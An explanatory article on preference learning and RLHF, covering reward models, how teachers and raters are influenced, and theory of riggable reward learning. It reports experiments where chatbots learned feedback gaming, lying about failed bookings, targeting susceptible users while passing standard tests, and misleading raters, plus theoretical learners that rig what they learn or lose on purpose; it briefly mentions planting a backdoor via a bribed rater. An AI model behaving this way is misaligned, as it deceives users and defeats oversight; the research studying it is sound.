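# Learning preferences from human feedback without being misled by the teacher's influence

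## How do machines learn preferences from feedback, and how can teaching change the answer?

Preference learning is a part of machine learning in which a system learns what people want from their judgements. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula, as with a helpful answer or a comfortable drive. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several stages in turning a raw language model into a product. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says it contributes mainly to style and to subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, developers add training that rewards correct results directly.

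The usual mathematical model treats feedback as a measurement of preferences that already exist. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write this assumption in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as y = f(H, x, ε), where the feedback y depends on the human H, the example x being judged and some random noise ε. They add that feedback often arises interactively, which the formula leaves out. Someone chooses the questions, writes the instructions and checks the work, and any of this can change what people report or even what they want. A system that ignores this influence will then learn something other than what people wanted before the teaching began.

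Influence is an effect of the teaching interaction on what someone prefers or what gets reported, compared with a stated baseline without that interaction. Feedback is influenced if it would have been different at the baseline.

### Learner, person and teacher

The learner is the system that infers preferences. The person is the human whose preferences it should learn, and the teacher is whoever supplies the feedback. A chatbot user who presses thumbs-up under a reply is both the person and the teacher. A paid rater who compares replies on behalf of millions of future users is a teacher, but is at most one of the many people whose preferences the system should learn.

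The teacher can also be a language model that developers use as a judge. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) models the judge's probability of preferring one answer to another separately from the target population's. A learner that treats the judge's labels as the population's can learn a reward that differs from the human target. The size of the difference depends on whether the judge's disagreements with people align with the features that determine the reward. A model can also be both learner and teacher, if a developer has it grade its own outputs.

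Reward learning typically assumes a single teacher, although real systems question many people who differ in expertise and attention. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) proves that a learner that knows how error-prone each teacher is will converge on the true reward function as the number of randomly chosen questions grows. The reward function is the rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better. But the proof assumes that every teacher errs at random, and less often when the difference between the options is large, so it does not cover a teacher who leans towards whatever the boss likes.

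### From comparisons to a reward

The most common kind of feedback in RLHF is the pairwise comparison, in which a teacher sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. People find this much easier than writing a good answer themselves, which is a large part of the method's appeal. The chosen answer isn't necessarily correct, since both may be wrong to different degrees.

To get from choices to rewards the learner needs a rule that connects them. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has reward r_A and answer B has reward r_B, then

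P(teacher chooses A) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both answers does not change the probability. Inverting the formula gives the gap implied by teachers' choices, which is ln(p / (1 − p)) if a share p of them choose A.

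Oddly, this means a little inconsistency in the teacher helps the learner. Suppose A is only slightly better than B. A perfectly consistent teacher picks A every time, so the learner cannot tell how much better A is. If the teacher sometimes picks B by mistake, the learner can infer that the difference is small. For this reason, Barnett and colleagues find that questioning the less reliable teacher is often more informative.

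A reward model is a trained model that estimates the reward function from such data. It is usually a language model with an extra output that produces a single number for a prompt and an answer. For each comparison, training tries to reduce the quantity −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is large when the model scores the rejected answer higher. Now suppose that a share p of the labels on one pair favour A, and let d be the gap that the model assigns. The average loss on that pair is

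−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)).

Its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p. In other words, the best-fitting gap is the one that reproduces the observed share of choices. Nothing in the calculation depends on why the share is p. (A real reward model fits thousands of pairs at once with the same parameters, so it matches each share only approximately.)

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the idealised solution to this optimisation problem, in which training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here r is the learned reward and β measures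 how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Because r is in the exponent, a modest difference in reward can produce a large difference in behaviour.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company asks raters to compare two answers to a question about a tax form. Answer A is brief and direct, while B is long and full of caveats. The raters are a fair sample of the customers the company wants to serve, so the people giving feedback are also the people whose preferences the company wants to learn. The company assigns each rater to one of two groups by coin toss. In one group, the request to compare the answers is neutral, and 60% choose A. In the other, a supervisor recommends B before the work begins, and 30% choose A.

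| Labels in the training data | Share choosing A | Inferred gap, r_A − r_B | Share of A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 60% | +0.41 | 84% |
| After the recommendation | 30% | −0.85 | 3% |
| Even mix of the two | 45% | −0.20 | 31% |

The last column assumes a β of 4 and a language model that initially gave A and B equally often. When trained on neutral labels, the model mostly gives the brief answer, but when trained on the supervisor's labels, it almost never does.

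The even mix is probably the most realistic row, since a company would seldom know which raters had heard what. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the general formula. If p₀ is the share preferring A without the disturbance, f the fraction of labels made under the disturbing condition and δ the shift it causes, the observed share is p₀ + fδ, which here is 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45. The learner therefore infers a mild preference for B that describes neither group. If only a third of the labels were made under the disturbing condition, the inferred gap between A and B would already be zero.

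Random mistakes that favour neither answer tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that reward learning still followed its predicted trend after noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. But the supervisor's recommendation pushes labels in one direction, so collecting more of them under the same conditions only makes the learner more confident in the 45% figure.

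### Three explanations for the same shift

At least three different things could have happened to the raters who heard the recommendation, and their labels look the same in every case.

Perhaps the supervisor mentioned that the tax rule in answer A changed last year. The raters still want a short, accurate answer, but they now believe that A is out of date. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which changed beliefs also led to changed labels, though the change was deliberate and did not involve a true fact. Priming participants' beliefs about the abilities of a simulated self-driving car altered which driving they preferred.

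Raters may also still prefer A but tick B because the supervisor reviews their work. Survey researchers have known for decades that people will make up an opinion to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the same happens when people label data for AI. People can also misreport their preferences for reasons other than deference. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm.

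The remaining possibility is that the recommendation changed the raters' taste. In that case, they have come to like caveats and would now pick B even in private. This is a preference shift, a change in the preference itself rather than in what the raters report.

Further observations could distinguish these explanations. Raters who learned a fact should go back to A if they find out it is false. Those who wanted to please should go back to A on an anonymous form, and those whose taste changed should not go back in either case. A real group would probably contain some of each. The labels cannot show whether a learner ought to disregard a change that came from a true fact.

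The neutral 60% is also open to question. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question makes salient, so some raters may have had no view about A and B until they were asked. The 60% is a baseline only in the sense that no supervisor recommended anything, and other influences may already have affected it.

### Four routes of influence

When the teacher is not the person whose preferences are being learned, the teacher can influence that person directly by giving advice. For example, a financial adviser who tells an automated planner how much risk a client will accept has usually talked to the client about risk first. Teachers also influence the result by choosing the questions, because labels exist only for the comparisons someone chooses. In RLHF, the rater often writes the prompt as well as judging the replies. Shapira and colleagues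 conjecture that this makes reward models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to favour answers that endorse a user's mistaken belief. A rater who holds a misconception will write it into the prompt and then prefer the reply that agrees with it, whereas an independent rater may not share the mistake. They have not tested this, and Lambert still lists as an open question whether prompt writers should label their own prompts.

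The learner can also influence the teacher. Developers prefer to collect comparisons on outputs from the model they are currently training, and anything in those outputs that raises approval without raising quality, such as a confident tone in a wrong answer, earns reward. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and an object instead of towards the object, because the two looked alike on the screen. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training favours whatever the raters approve of. Each round of feedback also shapes the outputs that raters see in the next round, so an early distortion can grow.

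The wording and layout of the task also influence people's answers, possibly without anyone meaning to persuade them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people the scoring rules of a small driving game and then asked them to compare pairs of routes. Some were asked "Which path do you prefer?" and others "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second wording shifted answers slightly but measurably towards the route that scored more points within the clip. Everyone learned the same scoring rules, so the wording changed how people turned them into an answer. The size of the effect is uncertain because each condition had only nine people. Tags on the options can matter more than the phrasing of the question. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), swapping the "human" and "AI" tags on two literary texts reversed the evaluators' choice in 32.5% of pairs.

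Third parties are people or organisations that give no feedback themselves but influence those who do. The supervisor in the worked example is one. An outsider could also plant a hidden trigger in the finished model by bribing a rater to reward harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears. The firms that employ raters may also influence their feedback. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that long exposure to distressing material could lead raters to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. This is still a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. If it holds, the shift would probably affect everyone working under the same conditions, so checking whether raters agree with one another would not reveal it.

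### The example as a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, draw ordinary preference learning this way. Arrows run from the prompt and the two answers to the rewards that the rater privately assigns, and from those rewards to the label. Adding the supervisor to the tax example creates three more paths:

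recommendation → belief about the answers → label

recommendation → preference → label

recommendation → label

A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. The mediator is belief when the supervisor conveys a fact, and preference when the supervisor changes the raters' taste. The bare arrow at the bottom represents the wish to please, which changes the label without changing belief or preference.

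A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it can make them move together even if neither affects the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. Expertise affects both which texts a rater sees and which ones the rater prefers. The tax example would have a similar problem if the supervisor briefed only the accountants instead of tossing a coin. If just 40% of the accountants would have chosen A without the recommendation, the recommendation would account for 10 of the 30 points between the groups, and the difference between accountants and other raters would account for the other 20.

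An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. The coin toss is an intervention because it determines who hears the recommendation, which removes any arrow from expertise to recommendation. With enough raters, the drop from 60% to 30% then measures the recommendation's average effect.

A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as what a rater who heard the supervisor and chose B would have chosen without the recommendation. Each rater has two potential labels, one with the recommendation and one without, and the company sees only one of them. Even a perfect experiment therefore can't determine exactly how much of the feedback was influenced. The recommendation must have changed the labels of at least 30% of raters, because the share choosing A fell from 60% to 30%. The true figure could be as high as 90%, if 60% of raters switched from A to B and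 another 30% contrarily switched from B to A. The data can't rule out such contrary raters, so their absence has to be assumed. Under that assumption, the recommendation changed the labels of exactly 30% of raters, and about 43% of those who chose B after hearing the supervisor would otherwise have chosen A.

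## Do AI systems change the feedback and preferences of the people who rate them?

AI systems can influence the people who rate them, much as the supervisor did in the tax example, because raters read what the system writes before judging it. Researchers have looked for this influence in people's ratings, beliefs and preferences. AI systems can clearly change ratings and beliefs. Whether they cause lasting changes in preferences is less clear, because most experiments ask people what they prefer soon after a conversation, and a new answer may come from a new belief or a wish to please rather than a new preference.

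### Altered ratings

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings can learn to win their approval in ways that harm them, as earlier simulations of recommender systems had suggested. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and scored the replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot to write more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second before starting the next round.

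The simulation had four settings. In the first, users had therapy-style conversations about a harmful habit such as gambling and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it. In the second, the chatbot handled bookings with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give low ratings if the chatbot admitted it. In the third, users asked whether they should try something risky, and were more satisfied with the rest of the conversation if they went ahead. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

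The chatbot had mostly behaved well before this training, but within a few rounds it encouraged the harmful habits, told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the drawbacks of risky choices and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

In those runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from traits in their profiles, such as being easily led, and behaved harmfully only with them. In another version, half the users were susceptible and only their favourite colour distinguished them from the rest. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the people who liked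 red.

Such selective behaviour is hard to detect. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored the same as before. The test questions probably did not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model often helped. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, which the filter was worse at catching.

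Because language models played the users, the experiment shows what training does if some people rate this way, but it cannot show how many do. The 2% result makes this less of a problem, since a small minority of such users is enough to produce the behaviour. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour feedback gaming because the chatbot exploited flaws in how users rated it without changing what they wanted, so the experiment is evidence only about ratings, not preferences.

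Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a related problem with real raters. They hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, and 10 students to judge computer programs. The raters had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements. They judged outputs from models before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Raters approved outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after RLHF, although the outputs were correct only slightly more often.

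| Task and training reward | Wrong judgements, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Someone tossing a coin would make wrong judgements half the time, so in the top row the raters ended up doing worse than chance. Laziness does not explain this, because they spent at least as long on the outputs of the RLHF models. The question-answering models had learned to invent or select evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that raters tended to run. (Its reward in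 training was for passing two simple tests, which the researchers used to imitate raters' habits. Only the question-answering models learned from human judgements.)

In the causal graph of the tax example, this influence acts through the raters' beliefs. The raters still wanted correct answers and had a financial incentive to find them, but they more often believed that wrong answers were right. The models were small and the time limits tight, so the size of the effect may differ in other rating work.

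In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and relied on the positive user data. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

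OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its later account calls the explanation an early assessment and gives no figures, so the episode cannot show how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings.

Randomised experiments show that people tend to reward sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants. People who received sycophantic replies rated them about 9% higher in quality than other people rated non-sycophantic ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic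 one as the AI they would most like to continue talking to. Neither result shows that an AI changed people's preferences, because they may have liked agreement all along.

### Altered beliefs

Sycophantic replies also changed what people believed about their own conduct. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI for eight rounds. Immediately afterwards, they rated how right they had been on a seven-point scale, and those who talked to a sycophantic version gave themselves about one point more than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They were also half a point less willing to repair the relationship. In the other experiment, 804 people read about a hypothetical conflict and imagined themselves in it, and the difference in how right they felt was two points.

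Neither experiment had a group that received no AI reply. In the experiment with hypothetical conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply matched the public consensus that the person was in the wrong. Some of the two-point difference may therefore come from that reply lowering people's confidence, rather than from the sycophantic reply raising it.

Larger experiments have measured attitudes to government policies. These attitudes combine beliefs about what a policy would do with preferences about outcomes, but AI seems to change them mainly by supplying factual claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. In the first two experiments, a persuasive AI raised agreement by 13.9 points more than a non-political chat did,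 compared with 8.3 points for elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

The AI lost its advantage over the debaters when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A learner therefore cannot assume that people who changed their minds after hearing many factual claims became better informed.

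These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Much of the decline may happen within the first month. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, but only 36% to 42% of their immediate effect remained after one month.

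Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain by people saying what they think researchers want to hear. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but the other 11 points could include both real persuasion that wore off and polite answers from people who never changed their minds.

Participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a topic chosen for them. To study more ordinary use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and paid people to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned the 3,160 participants to three groups. One group's chatbot received a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The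 other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations compared with the unmodified chatbot. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. One reason for the gap is that 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the topic, but the estimated effect on those who heard the chatbot's arguments was still only 0.068. The gap is also somewhat inflated because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old.

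Paid rating work probably resembles the open conversation more than everyday use does, since raters have to read outputs on topics they may not have chosen. The larger effects may therefore be a better guide for paid raters, and the smaller ones for users who occasionally press thumbs-up. Training on approval might also favour subtle persuasion. Velez and colleagues used a reward model to score replies to the same messages, and the subtly persuasive replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones.

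### Altered preferences

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human. They were then randomly assigned to a five-minute text chat with an AI or a human stranger, regardless of their choice. The final analysis included 944 people. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

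Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again, but their counts suggest that most of the difference between the groups came from people who talked to a human stranger and then became more willing to do so again. In the AI group, about 68% had chosen an AI before the chat, and that share rose by only two points afterward. In the human group, it fell from 62% to 45.5%. Because talking to a human also influences people, the human group is a poor baseline for what people would have preferred without either conversation.

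A longer study by the same researchers gives better evidence of a shift towards AI. They randomly assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they chose, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% in the personal group and went from 20.2% to 19.0% in the non-personal group. The final survey was at the end of the 28 days, so the study cannot show whether the change lasted.

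Even this may reflect a change in what people believe about AI rather than in what they want. In the five-minute experiments, people found the AI more emotionally supportive than they had expected. Someone who has always wanted a supportive listener will choose an AI more often after discovering that it is better at this than they thought. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that they recorded what people said they would choose, not whom they turned to in daily life.

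Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people in the US discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. People generally said they would rather ask friends and family for advice than the AI, but this stated preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted throughout. The sycophantic group also reported slightly lower satisfaction with their social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 points, but showed no detectable change in how much time they spent with other people.

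In one study, chatbots changed people's moral judgements, which may seem close to their basic values. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate the immorality of actions in various scenarios on a nine-point scale. Each person discussed four scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their rating and four with a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating in the leniency scenarios fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 after it, and was 6.8 at the two-week follow-up. Only 26 people had strictness scenarios, where the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the scenarios discussed with the neutral chatbot barely changed.

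However, people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, whatever happens in between, and this alone would move ratings in the direction the chatbot was arguing for. The neutral scenarios would not show this effect, because their average rating started near the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out, but a larger experiment that randomly assigned the direction the chatbot argued for would be more convincing. The follow-up reused the same scenarios, so people may have remembered their verdicts without adopting a new moral standard. Their views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed inconsistently, although the chatbot's instructions did not target punishment.

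None of these experiments separates a lasting preference shift from a change in what people report. To do that, researchers would have to correct any false beliefs people had picked up and then observe their private choices some time later.

The closest thing to such a test is another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 2,888 people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Donating costs money, so it is harder to dismiss than a stated opinion. On average, people gave 21 pence more after a conversation with an AI fundraiser than after a non-political chat, and about 7 pence more after a conversation with a professional human fundraiser. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of either conversation. A system that learned people's preferences from the first donations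 would therefore probably have overestimated how much they wanted to give a few months later.

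## What goes wrong when a learner can affect what it is taught?

The chatbots in those experiments followed researchers' instructions, or training pushed them towards whatever raters approved of. A learner that plans ahead could go further by choosing its questions for the answers they are likely to produce. It can do this if it acts while still learning its goal and people's answers determine that goal.

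Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates the problem with a deliberately absurd example. A machine is evenly split between two goals, one that values baking cakes and one that values causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth one point under the goal that values it. It can also ask its programmers which goal is correct, and their answer will be final. Suppose it has already worked out that they will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split and can score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by causing three deaths, so it doesn't ask and kills three people.

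*Cake, or death!*, the original post on this problem, traces the error to a badly designed learning rule, under which hearing the answer changes the machine's goal but correctly predicting it does not. Sound reasoning about facts does not have this flaw. Someone who trusts the weather forecast and is certain it will predict rain should already expect rain. More generally, a rational reasoner's current probability for a claim equals the average of the probabilities it might hold after seeing the evidence, so the reasoner cannot expect the evidence to move that probability in a particular direction. This principle is called conservation of expected evidence, and Armstrong proposes that a machine's beliefs about its goals should obey it too.

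### Histories, environments and learned rewards

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea into a general theory. In its model, the learner takes a fixed number of actions and makes an observation after each one. The full record is a complete history, h. A policy π is the learner's rule for choosing its next action from the history so far. An environment μ determines how likely each observation is after each action. The learner does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior ξ, which gives a probability to each environment it considers possible.

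A reward-learning process ρ is any rule that assigns probabilities to the candidate reward functions R once the history is complete:

P(R | h, ρ).

This definition is broad enough to include a rule that copies the reward function from a note, even if the learner wrote the note.

The learner looks for the policy with the highest value, which is

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h).

The first part is the probability of each history under the policy. The second part is that history's score under the reward function that the history itself determines. The learner can therefore raise V either by doing better on a given reward function or by steering towards histories that lead to a reward function on which high scores are easy.

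In ordinary RLHF, developers usually train the reward model first and optimise against it afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues instead study a learner that does both at once, and assume it knows how its actions affect what it will learn. A chatbot that developers keep retraining on its users' ratings is closer to this learner, though it need not plan so far ahead.

### A career decision under three sets of beliefs

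In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Both parents always give a definite answer, and the child treats the first answer as final. If the answer is "banker", the child's reward function becomes R_B, which pays 10. If it is "doctor", the reward function becomes R_D, which pays 1. (The numbers reflect an assumption that success comes more easily in banking, and have no bearing on which career is right.)

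The learning rule never changes, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents. BD is the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The names BB, DB and DD follow the same pattern, with the mother's answer first.

| The child's belief before asking | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
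|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, equally likely | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| BB, BD, DB or DD, equally likely | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | 100% | 0% | riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment, so that the learner's actions can reveal it but cannot change it. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, and for every history it must satisfy

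P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ).

The right-hand side describes a learner that uses the history to judge which environment it is probably in, then looks up the reward function for that environment. The child does this if the parents are sure to agree. The rule η assigns banking to BB and medicine to DD, and the child can learn from either parent's answer which of those worlds is real.

A process is unriggable if, from every point in a history, the expected reward function is the same under every policy. We calculate it by averaging the candidate reward functions after each history, weighted by their probabilities, and then averaging the results over the histories that the policy could produce. In the second row of the table, the result is (R_B + R_D)/2 whichever parent the child asks.

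A learner in an unriggable process can still decide how much to find out. *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a coin that has already landed, unseen, and whose upper side determines the reward function. If the learner looks, it becomes certain of heads or tails, with even odds of each, and if it doesn't look, its probability of heads stays at 50%. The average probability of heads is 50% either way. If the learner can instead turn the coin to heads, it can raise that probability to 100%, and the process becomes riggable.

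In the third row, the child already knows what each parent will say. Asking the mother leads to R_B and a reward of 10, while asking the father leads to R_D and a reward of 1, so a child who maximises V asks the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, and is choosing a career by choosing whom to ask.

The tax example would also be riggable if the learner could decide whether the supervisor spoke to the raters first, because that choice determines which answer the learner can expect to rate higher. But the definition does not determine which result is correct, so the company still needs a baseline.

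### Why the middle case is influenceable

The first two rows of the table have identical percentages, but only the first is uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues prove this by contradiction, starting from the assumption that a suitable rule η exists for the second row.

If the mother says banker, the child must be in BB or BD, which are equally likely, and the learning rule makes R_B certain. The average of two probabilities is 1 only if both are 1, so η must make R_B certain in BD.

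If the father says doctor, the child must be in BD or DD, again with equal probability, and the learning rule makes R_D certain. By the same reasoning, η must make R_D certain in BD.

The two reward functions cannot both be certain in the same world, so no such η exists. In a world where the parents disagree, the child's career depends on which parent the child asks, not on anything about the world itself.

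The process is unriggable only because the child happens to be equally likely to hear "banker" from either parent. The chance is P(BB) + P(BD) from the mother and P(BB) + P(DB) from the father, and these are equal only if BD and DB are equally likely. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that almost any new information would make these chances unequal. For instance, suppose the child finds the mother's diary and learns that she will say "banker". Her answer is now certain, while the father's is still 50–50. Asking her has an expected reward of 10, against 5.5 for asking him, so the child can rig the outcome. If the parents were sure to agree, the same diary would settle both answers, and it still would not matter whom the child asked.

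### An unriggable learner that plays to lose

Even without new information, an unriggable process can go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a machine about to play chess. A coin toss decides which side it plays and, normally, which reward function it has. On heads, it plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and gets the reward if white does not win. Before the toss, the machine can take an action that swaps the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

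Whether or not the machine makes the swap, there is a 50% chance that its reward will depend on white winning, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the machine gets its reward when its opponent wins. Losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so a machine that maximises V will make the swap and then lose on purpose.

The problem does not show up in the average because the machine has changed which goal goes with which situation, while leaving each goal equally likely overall. Armstrong had found a similar loophole in 2015. In it, the cake-or-death machine can make three of one product but only one of the other, and will find out which is which before it has to act. Without further guidance, it expects to score 1.5 by making three of the easy one. If it asked a question to which it knew the answer would be "the moral option is the hard one", it would make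 one of the hard product and score only 1. It therefore avoids asking, even though cake and death remain equally likely to be the right goal whatever it does.

Armstrong's solution is a stricter condition that an action must not change the expected probability of any goal, given any fact about the world. The chess machine fails this test because, if the coin is going to land heads, the probability that the machine's reward depends on white winning is 100% without the swap and 0% with it.

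### Guarantees and sure losses

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Before acting, the learner assigns a probability to each environment, and each environment has fixed probabilities for the reward functions. Evidence will change the probabilities the learner assigns to the environments, but the average of their possible later values always equals their current values. The expected reward function is therefore the same whatever policy the learner follows.

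An unriggable process is not always uninfluenceable, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same probabilities for all observations and the same expected reward function after each history. Constructing it may require adding environments that the learner had not considered.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains this by imagining that the parents have no opinions of their own, and that a ghost with a firm view on the child's career possesses whichever parent the child asks. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, the child has the same chance of hearing each answer as in the second row of the table. But there is now a fact about which career is right, namely the ghost's view, and the child can learn it by asking either parent. Finding the ghost's diary would not make the process riggable,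 because it would change what the child expects to hear from both parents equally.

The equivalence can also require strange new reward functions. The paper gives a second construction for the career example that keeps the original four worlds. The reward function is 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D in BB, 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B in DD, and the average of R_B and R_D in the two mixed worlds. The functions for BB and DD count success in the other profession against the child, which nobody proposed as a career goal. With the payoffs above, the three functions come to 14.5, −3.5 and 5.5. A child who hears "banker" is equally likely to be in BB or a mixed world, so the expected reward is (14.5 + 5.5)/2 = 10. After "doctor" it is (5.5 − 3.5)/2 = 1. Both averages are the same as before.

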